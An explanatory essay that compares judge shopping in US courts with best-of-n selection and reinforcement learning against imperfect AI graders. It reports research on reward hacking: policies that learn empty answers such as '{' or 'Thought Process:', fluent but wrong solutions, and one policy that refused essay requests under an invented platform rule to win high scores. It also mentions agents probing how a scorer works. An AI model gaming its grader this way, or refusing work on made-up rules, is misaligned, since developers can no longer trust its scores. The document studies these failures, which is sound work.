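Charles had called the chambers of Myron Thompson, another judge, before the clerks assigned his team's case. According to Burke's order, Charles denied this four times under oath before admitting it. Mother Jones' *How federal judges put a trans civil rights lawyer under criminal investigation* (2025), which is sympathetic to the lawyers, reports that he corrected himself within minutes, after the judges read his phone number to him.

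Eagan and Doss argued that Rule 41 let them dismiss for any reason, including the judge's identity, and that they could not have broken a rule nobody had written down. They also said they were trying to get a randomly chosen judge, not escape one, because Axon's case had reached Burke by an unexplained transfer. Burke answered that Rule 41 guarantees plaintiffs a dismissal but doesn't protect lawyers who use it to manipulate the choice of judge.

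The claim that they only wanted a lottery fits poorly with their later conduct. They considered refiling in the Northern District, where they could have had one, but one of them testified that they worried about drawing Burke again. Eagan said she used new plaintiffs to avoid accusations of judge shopping. The argument about the missing rule is stronger. In the BellSouth case, the appeals court had condemned attempts to manipulate assignments, but that case was about hiring a judge's relative, and a lawyer could reasonably have thought that using an unconditional right to dismiss was different.

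Burke also went too far when he wrote that a lawyer who shops for a judge "assumes a judge's complete infidelity to his or her oath". A lawyer can believe a judge is honest and still expect to lose before that judge. Asylum judges in the same building grant very different shares of similar claims, and few people would conclude that half of them are breaking their oaths.

Seven law professors urged the appeals court to overturn the sanctions. They argued that federal law doesn't forbid judge shopping and that the order could discourage lawyers from taking unpaid cases, according to Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*. The three lawyers' appeal was still undecided at the end of January 2026, when Eagan and Doss filed another brief. Prosecutors had also indicted Charles in August 2025 for making a false statement, but a court dismissed the indictment in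 a sealed order, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026) reported in June.

The Alabama proceedings show how much time and effort it takes to police redrawing through sanctions. To punish lawyers under its inherent powers, a court in that circuit must find that they acted in bad faith, and recklessness alone isn't enough. Few lawyers boast as Fieger did, and in Alabama, judges needed five days of hearings before the panel, three more before Burke, and almost three years to establish what the lawyers had intended. Even when judge shopping is clear, a sanction may not survive appeal. In *Hernandez v. City of El Monte*, an appeals court agreed that a judge may dismiss a case for judge shopping but reversed the dismissal because the judge had not considered milder penalties.

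### Sending the case back to the first judge

A related-case rule sends a new case to a judge who has or has had a similar one. It is much easier to enforce because the court doesn't need to establish why the plaintiff refiled. If the rule works every time, plaintiffs gain nothing by refiling. In Puerto Rico, plaintiffs who had just lost a request for an injunction dismissed their case and almost immediately filed it again with their names in a different order. The court returned the case to the first judge and fined their lawyers.

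Clerks often learn about the earlier case only if the plaintiff mentions it. In April 2025, a company in southern Florida dismissed a suit against 102 online sellers and filed a new one three days later. According to *Court “Sanctions” SAD Scheme Judge Shopping*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the new complaint didn't mention the old case, and the company filed the sellers' names under seal after the new judge had received the case. The new judge still noticed that the sellers were the same. Plaintiffs would still have a good reason to try refiling if a rule missed half of all refilings.

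Better disclosure would help. Fackrell argues in the abstract of her article on Schedule A cases for local rules that increase transparency. For example, a court could require plaintiffs to list any earlier case against the same defendants, including defendants they had dropped by amendment, and have software compare the names before assigning a judge. Clerks could do this even when the names are sealed from the public.

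But a rule that sends related cases to a particular judge also gives litigants a way to reach that judge. The second Alabama team tried this before it drew Burke. It marked its challenge as related to a closed case about driver's licences in which Judge Thompson had ruled for transgender plaintiffs. One of its lawyers testified that the cases overlapped in science, facts and legal arguments, but also that he thought Thompson would be favourable. Lawyers on the other team thought the plan was a fantasy. It failed when the clerks assigned the case at random to Chief Judge Emily Marks, and the second team's lawyers learned that they would have to ask her to transfer it.

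In October 2026, both sides in a dispute over voting in California tried to use such a rule, according to RedState, a conservative site that criticises the outcome. The Justice Department sued to stop California from counting the ballots of suspected noncitizens until officials had verified their citizenship. It told the court the suit was related to a case about voter lists before Judge Mark Scarsi. California objected and pointed instead to a case before Judge David Carter, who in January had dismissed the department's demand for the state's voter rolls and accused it of hiding its motives. The clerks gave the new suit to a third judge, John Holcomb, but it moved to Carter within a day.

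In that court, cases count as related if they arise from closely connected events, raise substantially similar questions, or would require a lot of duplicate work if two judges heard them. Both of the department's suits concern voter registration in California, so the state can argue that they belong before the same judge. RedState replies that the January case was about access to records, while the new one is about which ballots count. It adds that Carter decided the earlier case from the complaint and written arguments, without a trial, so another judge would have little evidence to catch up on. That is a fair objection to the claim that the transfer saves work, though RedState concedes that the reassignment may have been proper under the local rules.

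Who decides whether two cases are related also matters. In the California court, the judge with the older case can agree to take the new one, and the parties have seven days to object. In the Middle District of Alabama, the lawyers had to ask the judge who had drawn the new case to give it up. The California procedure is easier to exploit because a judge who wants an important case can help bring it in. A court could avoid this by giving the decision to a judge with no interest in either case.

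Courts also have to choose how similar two cases must be for the later one to go to the earlier judge. A narrow rule, limited to the same claims against the same defendants, would have returned Marshall's sellers to the first judge who had them. It would also have given California and the Justice Department little to argue about. But it might not have covered the Alabama lawyers' new suit, which had different plaintiffs and named some different officials as defendants. A rule broad enough to cover that suit would also let litigants choose from more earlier cases, and so from more judges.

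## What does best-of-n selection do with an imperfect grader?

A developer who uses best-of-n gives several answers to the same grader and keeps the one with the highest score, unlike a plaintiff who takes the same complaint to a new judge. The policy has to write with enough randomness that the answers differ. If several answers tie for the top score, the software picks one at random or takes the first.

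Developers can also have the grader score the same answer several times, or enter many versions of a model in a public ranking and publish only the best result.

Scoring the same answer again is the closest of these to refiling a lawsuit, because the submission stays the same and only the verdict can change. Keeping the highest of five scores would raise the score without improving the answer. A developer can average the scores instead, an option that a plaintiff doesn't have with five judges. Entering many versions in a ranking resembles refiling in another way, because the developer can withdraw a bad result before the public sees it.

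### Why a grader that looks accurate can choose badly

Developers often check a grader by measuring how closely its scores correlate with trusted ones across many prompts, but this can be misleading. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Suppose an easy question has two answers that deserve 90 and 80 marks, and a hard question has two that deserve 40 and 30. A grader gives the easy pair 80 and 90 and the hard pair 30 and 40. Across all four answers, its scores correlate at 0.92 with the correct marks, because it scores the answers to the easy question much higher. But best-of-two would pick the worse answer to each question.

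Landesberg (2026) measured this problem in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from one Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with the dataset's reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

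To see what this meant for selection, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain the grader captured:

recovery = (average quality of the grader's choices − average quality of random choices) ÷ (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random choices)

Recovery is 0% for a grader that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick. About 81% of the variation in the reference labels came from differences between prompts, which don't help a grader choose among answers to the same prompt.

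The result depends heavily on the grader. When Landesberg tried five graders on the same sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. The reference labels are also imperfect, so graders may have lost credit for some good choices.

In ordinary best-of-n, all the answers come from one policy. Landesberg also tested this setup, using four answers per prompt from one Llama model, and recovery was only 2.2%. The test had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result gives no reason to think that selection is easier when one policy writes all the answers.

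### What ties do to selection

GPT-5 could have given any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, and 99% of prompts had a tie for first place. Best-of-n picks at random among tied answers. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, the chosen answer will have an average true quality of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best one.

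Asking the grader which of two answers is better avoids many of these ties. In another test, on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that GPT-5's separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while its direct comparisons tied on only 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. It was right on 78.5% of the pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels had not, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had scored equally.

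That test only asked the grader to choose between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made recovery look better. When Landesberg had graders compare all six possible pairs of four answers to each prompt, recovery was lower than with separate scores. It fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% in the main test that neither figure should be taken as typical. Still, a developer can't assume that direct comparison will help.

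Repeated scoring helped a little. When GPT-5 scored each answer five times and Landesberg averaged the scores, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the broken ties therefore did not lead to a better choice. Much of the variation between repeated scores is noise, which can break a tie in favour of either answer.

### When selection works well

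Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got much more encouraging results in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Two small policies answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, and two graders chose among 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to each. A third, larger model scored the chosen answers. In all 32 combinations of policy, grader, subject and number of answers, the chosen answers scored higher on average than a single answer from the same policy. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four answers and 17.2 with 40.

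The gain therefore grew by a factor of about 2.2. This is close to what the simple model described earlier predicts, since the expected maximum of 40 normally distributed scores is about 2.1 times that of four. There was no sign that the larger samples had begun to yield answers that the graders badly overrated.

Part of the apparent conflict with Landesberg comes from how they measure success. If a random answer averages 50 points and the best of four averages 70, a grader that recovers 21% of that gap adds about four points. Zhang and colleagues would count that as a success, while Landesberg would stress the 16 points that the grader missed.

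The graders also had different information. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should contain and avoid. A chatbot answering a new question usually has no such list. The larger model that scored the chosen answers used the same rubric, so if the rubric gave credit for something useless, including it would improve both an answer's chance of being chosen and its final score.

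The range of answers probably mattered as well. Choosing well is easier when some answers are clearly bad, and small policies are likely to produce more of those. In Landesberg's data, adding one deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though its ability to distinguish the other four had not changed. No experiment has yet varied the rubric and the range of answers separately, so it is unclear which explains more of the difference.

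Even with a rubric, selection can do harm if the grader judges unfinished work. Zhang and colleagues also tested beam search, in which the policy writes several possible next lines and the grader picks the most promising one for the policy to continue from. On science questions, a single ordinary answer from Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 on average. When the grader chose among four continuations at each step, the finished answers scored 40.5 with one grader and 45.7 with the other. Beam search improved scores for most other combinations in the experiment, especially with more continuations. But when the software keeps only one continuation at each step, the policy can't return to a better opening that the grader rejected.

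### When more samples make the answer worse

Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that too much selection can undo the gains it first brings. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used a small model to pick the best of n answers and the gold model to measure how good the chosen answers were.

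As n grew, the gold model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. The curve closely followed a simple formula:

change in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n depends on n in the way described earlier. The number α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further selection pulls it down. The score peaks when d equals α ÷ 2β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen only for illustration:

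| Answers sampled | Change in gold score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 samples does hardly better than choosing from four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

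The independent, normally distributed errors described earlier would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to unusual answers. A reward model learns from typical answers, so its scores are less reliable for the unusual ones that extreme selection finds. This problem was smaller for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

The 2022 study found no simple rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They repeated the set-up with newer models, up to 300,000 labelled pairs and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The gain at the best value of n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 pairs to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

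The exact shape of the growth is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Growth in proportion to the number of pairs, or to its square root, fitted much worse. The growth was also slow when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues recommend that the allowed KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant labelled pairs, so a developer with less data should stop sampling answers earlier. But both studies located the peak using the gold model's scores, which a developer with only an ordinary grader doesn't have. The grader's own scores keep rising past the peak, so the developer needs a held-out check to find it.

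Both studies also used a model in place of people. A real reward model learns from human choices, which may not reflect what people want, and neither experiment measures that additional error.

### Sampling until an answer passes

Some graders only accept or reject. A programmer can have a policy keep generating code until it passes a set of tests, much as a plaintiff might refile until they get a favourable judge. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why this can improve results only up to a point.

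Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability q, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. That share is its false-positive rate. Then:

share of accepted answers that are correct = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × f)

If 20% of sampled answers are correct (q) and the grader accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones (f), about 71% of accepted answers are correct. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the grader accepts one, but the chance that the accepted answer is correct stays at 71%. A policy that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will therefore beat this one, however many samples this one takes. The limit disappears only if the grader never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks formal proofs.

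Stroebl and colleagues tested best-of-n selection on two sets of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the grader and a much more thorough set of tests to check which accepted programs worked. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

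The ceiling is lower for hard tasks, which also need the most attempts. Suppose a policy solves easy tasks on 80% of attempts and hard tasks on 2%, and the grader has the same 10% false-positive rate. After five attempts, the grader has almost certainly accepted an answer to an easy task, but about half of the hard tasks still have no accepted answer. If the policy keeps trying, nearly every newly accepted answer will be for a hard task, and 83% of those answers will be wrong.

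Whether to continue then depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues compared penalties for a wrong answer ranging from zero to eight times the value of a correct one. Even without counting computing time, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero when the harm from an undetected bug outweighed the benefit of a working program.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the ceiling has to be measured again for newer ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often than those from weaker models. This can be consistent with the earlier result. Suppose a strong policy is right 90% of the time and the grader accepts 30% of its mistakes, three times the rate for the weak policy above. About 97% of its accepted answers are still correct, compared with 71%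 for the weak policy, because it makes few mistakes. But a developer who switches to a better model and assumes the old false-positive rate still applies will overestimate how reliable the accepted answers are.

### Testing many models and publishing one

Developers can also apply best-of-n to whole models. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and ranks models publicly by users' votes on which answer is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

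In a simulation, testing ten versions and publishing the best raised the score by about 100 points. On a scale like the Arena's, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests. As with a refiled complaint, none of the gain is real if the versions are identical and their scores differ only because different users voted on them.

Picking the highest of ten normally distributed scores would produce an average gain of 100 points only if their standard deviation were about 65 points, so a large gain probably requires real differences between versions. Users benefit from those differences only if the company releases the winning version, and Singh and colleagues point out that the version released to the public need not be the one in the ranking.

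A company can also use private tests to learn what Arena users ask and which answers they prefer, then train its models to suit them. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A plaintiff who refiles can likewise learn what each judge objects to, but gets far fewer chances.

Several members of the team work for Cohere, which submits models to the Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome, though the count of Meta's versions doesn't depend on it. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to users unusually rarely, and they asked the organisers about this in November 2024. The next month the organisers published a policy in which they promised to show models at a consistent rate, but the team reported that disparities continued.

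Some private testing is justified because it lets a company find weaknesses before release, and if the company releases the version that users liked best, users get a better model. Singh and colleagues accept that private tests can be useful but want the Arena to publish every score permanently. They also suggest limiting private versions to, for example, three per company at a time. That limit alone would not stop a company from testing 27 versions in nine rounds, just as a plaintiff can refile one case after another. If every score were published, a company could still advertise its best result, but readers could see how many attempts it took.

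## How does a trained policy find the errors of its grader?

Training updates the policy after each batch of answers, whereas best-of-n leaves it unchanged. When the grader scores an answer too highly, training makes that answer more likely in the next batch, where the grader can overrate it again.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into an extreme case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* while training a policy, the language model Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded each answer by comparing it with a reference answer and replying yes or no. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its answers were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." with nothing after them. The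 grader accepted about 90% of these empty answers.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal answers, this grader agreed with human reviewers almost as well as GPT-4o did. But normal answers rarely stop after two words, so the test did not measure how the grader would treat the answers that training eventually produced.

### How one mistake becomes a habit

Suppose the policy answers a hard maths question eight times. Seven answers are genuine but wrong attempts, and the grader rejects them. The eighth is a single "{", and the grader accepts it by mistake. Under group-relative training, the "{" gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each genuine attempt gets about −0.4. The update makes "{" more likely and attempts at a solution slightly less likely. The next time the policy is given a hard question, it is more likely to write "{" and get another reward.

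The habit can spread because the same model answers every question. It can submit "{" in answer to any of them, whereas the solution to one maths problem is useless for the next. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that exploitation grew with the range of prompts on which a trick worked, although whether exploitation rose or fell also depended on the size of the updates. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

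Researchers disagree about whether training makes exploits more common or whether the policy inherits them from the model it started as. *Wrong the Same Way* cites a comparison in which a trained model's wrong programs seemed to be ones the original model already wrote. Both accounts can be partly right, since a policy has to produce an exploit before training can reward it. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8% during training. The grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of all answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 answers, so training can very quickly make an exploit common if the policy already produces it.

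### Which errors a policy can learn

A policy can't learn to exploit a grader that accepts wrong answers at random, because those answers have no feature it could repeat to make acceptance more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one of those studies, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths test, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were right. Some models are less robust, and a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

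Errors that depend on the answer itself can do far more damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader wrongly accepted answers that contained a trigger, the word "python". The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a correct grader. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because it gave too small an advantage over ordinary answers.

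Some systematic errors are fairly harmless. One policy trained on programming exercises whose tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated its training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed its accuracy on separate tests.

### Which error comes first

A grader may have many such weaknesses, and a developer would like to know which one the policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that it will be the one that earns rewards fastest at the start. They call this rate the pattern's exposure:

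exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the pattern × grader's false-positive rate for the pattern

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step, 4% of them are just "{", and the grader accepts "{" 63% of the time. Then about 6.5 of these answers are rewarded per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.63). If the grader accepts another pattern 90% of the time but the policy writes it in only 0.3% of answers, that pattern is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The policy should find "{" first, even though the grader accepts the other pattern more often.

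Lyu and colleagues tested this with a small policy of 1.5 billion parameters that answered maths problems with whole-number answers. They listed 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer, from stray symbols to fake system messages demanding approval. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers matched any of these patterns, far too few for training to reinforce.

They therefore planted the patterns before the main training, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of these with the patterns. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This let them change how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often the grader accepted it. To measure acceptance, they submitted each pattern to the grader as the answer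 to each of 471 problems.

The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven graders. Three of the runs used a policy without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposures before training. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that were wrong in that way and accepted by the grader had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. Patterns were exploited in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

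The 12 successes aren't independent, because all 12 runs started from the same three fine-tuned policies. Six further runs provide a cleaner test. Each had its own starting policy, with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure predicted one pattern and either frequency or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

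Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main graders, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. Testing the grader alone is therefore a good way to find dangerous patterns, though it poorly predicts which of them the policy will exploit first.

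Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will begin. The fitted formula gives about step 41 for an exposure of 6.5 and about step 138 for an exposure of 2. Patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before the researchers counted them as exploited, so a pattern that earns rewards three times as fast reaches that point in about a third of the time. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within the 300 steps of a main run.

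A more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. One of the graders was a version of another, trained specifically to check maths answers. It graded about 98% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93% for the original. But it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The policy exploited the specialised grader in all three runs on hard questions, but the original in only one.

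### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues ran the same experiments on hard questions, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the grader only on hard questions. On easy questions, no pattern became established, even with exposures of up to 9.4.

One reason is that rewards count for more when they are scarce. If the grader accepts a share q of the answers in a group, group-relative training gives each accepted answer this advantage:

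advantage of an accepted answer = √((1 − q) ÷ q)

An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.0 if the grader accepts 20% of the answers, but only 0.73 if it accepts 65%. Lyu and colleagues observed similar shares early in training. They calculated that an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard question as on an easy one.

The other reason is that a pattern also loses ground each time the grader rejects it. It gains on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Including the rejections, the average is:

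average advantage of a pattern = (its false-positive rate − q) ÷ √(q × (1 − q))

A pattern with a false-positive rate of 63% has an average advantage of about +1.1 on hard questions, where q is 20%, and slightly below zero on easy questions, where q is 65%. A policy that can solve a question gets as much reward for solving it as for writing "{".

The hard and easy questions also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But the calculation suggests that a developer can't avoid the problem just by choosing easier questions. A policy learns little from questions it nearly always solves, so the most useful training questions may also be the ones where exploits gain the most reward.

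### Closing a loophole

Fixing the first loophole may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The first exploit may not last, even without a fix. In one run with two planted patterns, the policy at first wrote "{" more often than "Thought process:", but the grader accepted "Thought process:" more often. The exposure was 4.3 for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:", and the policy exploited "{" first, at step 40. Once "{" filled most of the groups, the average reward rose to roughly the rate at which the grader accepted "{". Only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could then become more common, and "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by the end of training. Exposure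 measures the starting policy, so it can't predict these later changes.

A broader repair is to retrain the grader. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 worked solutions and labelled these openings as wrong. A grader trained on them together with 160,000 ordinary examples accepted ten kinds of empty answer only 0.1% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The retrained grader's training data did not include those ten answers, and the grader still agreed with human reviewers as well as GPT-4o did. However, a fixed list of ten answers is an easier test than a policy that keeps producing new ones.

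Hiding the question from the grader also helped in mathematics. On one set of school problems, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate for empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero when the model saw only the answer and the reference. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the answer they are supposed to grade. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A grader also often needs to see the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable, and on the school problems it raised the rate to 95.5%.

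The results of Lyu and colleagues may not carry over to larger policies or other subjects. Without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. But the training run that collapsed into "Thought Process:" had no planted patterns either. Language models often begin worked answers with such phrases, so the policy in that run may only have had to learn to stop early. Measuring exposure also requires a list of patterns to look for, and a more capable policy may find one that isn't on the list.

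### When the held-out check is fooled too

In all these cases, a developer who checked the answers against an answer key would have seen the problem. Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers often use another language model as the held-out check, and that model can be fooled too.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller graders to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then trained policies against those graders. Some graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first.

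Most policies trained with the graders that scored immediately eventually got the maximum score from their own grader, but the large model's scores for them followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger graders only delayed the fall. With the reasoning graders, the large model's scores for the policies kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

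When the researchers read the answers, they found that the high scores were undeserved. One policy, trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was asked to write about habits that lead to success. It refused, cited an invented platform rule against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. It used the same strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the large model still gave these answers high scores.

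The trick also worked on a grader that was not used in training. In this test, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from two other models did not do as well there, so the result depends on the starting model.

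The policies may have fooled the large model partly because the smaller graders were trained on its written reasoning and picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning graders without that material, the policies fooled their own graders but not the large model. This doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled too. It may share the weakness, and such a shared error would also be a problem for a pool of graders.

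Agreement with the large model, the usual measure of a grader's quality, did not predict how the large model would score the trained policies. One of the reasoning graders agreed with the large model slightly less often than the best of the graders that scored immediately, yet policies trained on the reasoning grader got much higher scores from the large model.

### Does a better grader solve the problem?

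A grader might resist exploitation because it is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it is more capable than the policy. If only the grader's skill matters, a developer can keep using a good grader as its policies improve, but if the gap in capability matters, the developer has to keep replacing the grader. The two explanations are hard to separate because, for any given policy, a better grader also exceeds the policy's capability by more.

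Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether a policy takes longer to exploit a grader that has a bigger lead over it. The study trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The graders had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and saw no reference answers. In the most telling comparison, the smaller policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter grader and the larger policy against a 7-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion grader had the bigger lead over its policy, in both relative size and measured skill, yet its policy reached the study's main threshold for exploitation 3.5 times sooner.

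Across all 12 combinations of policy and grader, graders that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start tended to be fooled less by the end. This supports the grader's own skill as the explanation, but Wang calculates that 12 combinations are too few to rule out the gap in ability between policy and grader. Only one grader was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about policies that are clearly more capable than their graders. Wang, the sole author, directed an AI agent that ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and he reports that he checked all the results.

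Late in training, even the best grader in the study accepted about half of the wrong answers, up from roughly a fifth at the start, and the other graders accepted 76% to 99%. The policies' accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four percentage points. Under a grader with 1 billion parameters, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the same policy for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy stayed at about 32%, so the grader caused the drop.

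The exploits were also harder to recognise than "{", because they were mostly fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the grader accepted it. Of 220 accepted answers that the AI agent classified, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. A developer can't ban such answers with a simple rule and would find it difficult to list them in advance to measure exposure to them.

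### A lawyer who knows the judge

A lawyer who files in Wichita Falls can read Judge O'Connor's past rulings and build the complaint around the kinds of arguments that persuaded him. A trained policy also learns to give answers that suit its grader, but it has no rulings to read. In a typical run by Lyu and colleagues, the policy wrote 76,800 answers and received only the grader's decision to accept or reject each one.

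Lawyers can reason from past rulings to an argument they have never tried, whereas the policy can only be rewarded for something it already writes occasionally. If the grader always accepts some absurd answer but the policy never produces it, training will not find that error.

A lawyer, however, has few chances to experiment, and a judge can notice what the lawyer is doing, as Judge Blakey did when he looked into Marshall's earlier filings. There is usually also an opponent to point out bad arguments. A grader with fixed weights has no memory of previous answers, so it was as likely to accept "{" the thousandth time as the first. These experiments also had no opponent to argue against the policy.

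This difference may shrink as AI agents become able to investigate their surroundings while they work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how its scorer worked. An agent that figures this out could use an exploit deliberately the first time, without stumbling on it during training.

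## Have random-assignment rules stopped judge shopping?

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policymaking body, asked trial courts to randomly assign a judge from the whole district whenever a plaintiff wants to block a state or national policy. If every court had agreed, filing in Wichita Falls would no longer have guaranteed a plaintiff Judge O'Connor. But the courts were free to refuse, and O'Connor's court did. The limited evidence so far suggests that judge shopping has continued.

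### What the 2024 policy covers

The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024), which one of its committees issued later the same week, gives the policy's exact wording. The policy applies to civil suits that seek to bar or require statewide enforcement of a state law or nationwide enforcement of a federal law. "Law" includes regulations, policies and executive orders. The plaintiff may seek an injunction or a declaratory judgment, in which the court states what the law is without ordering anyone to act.

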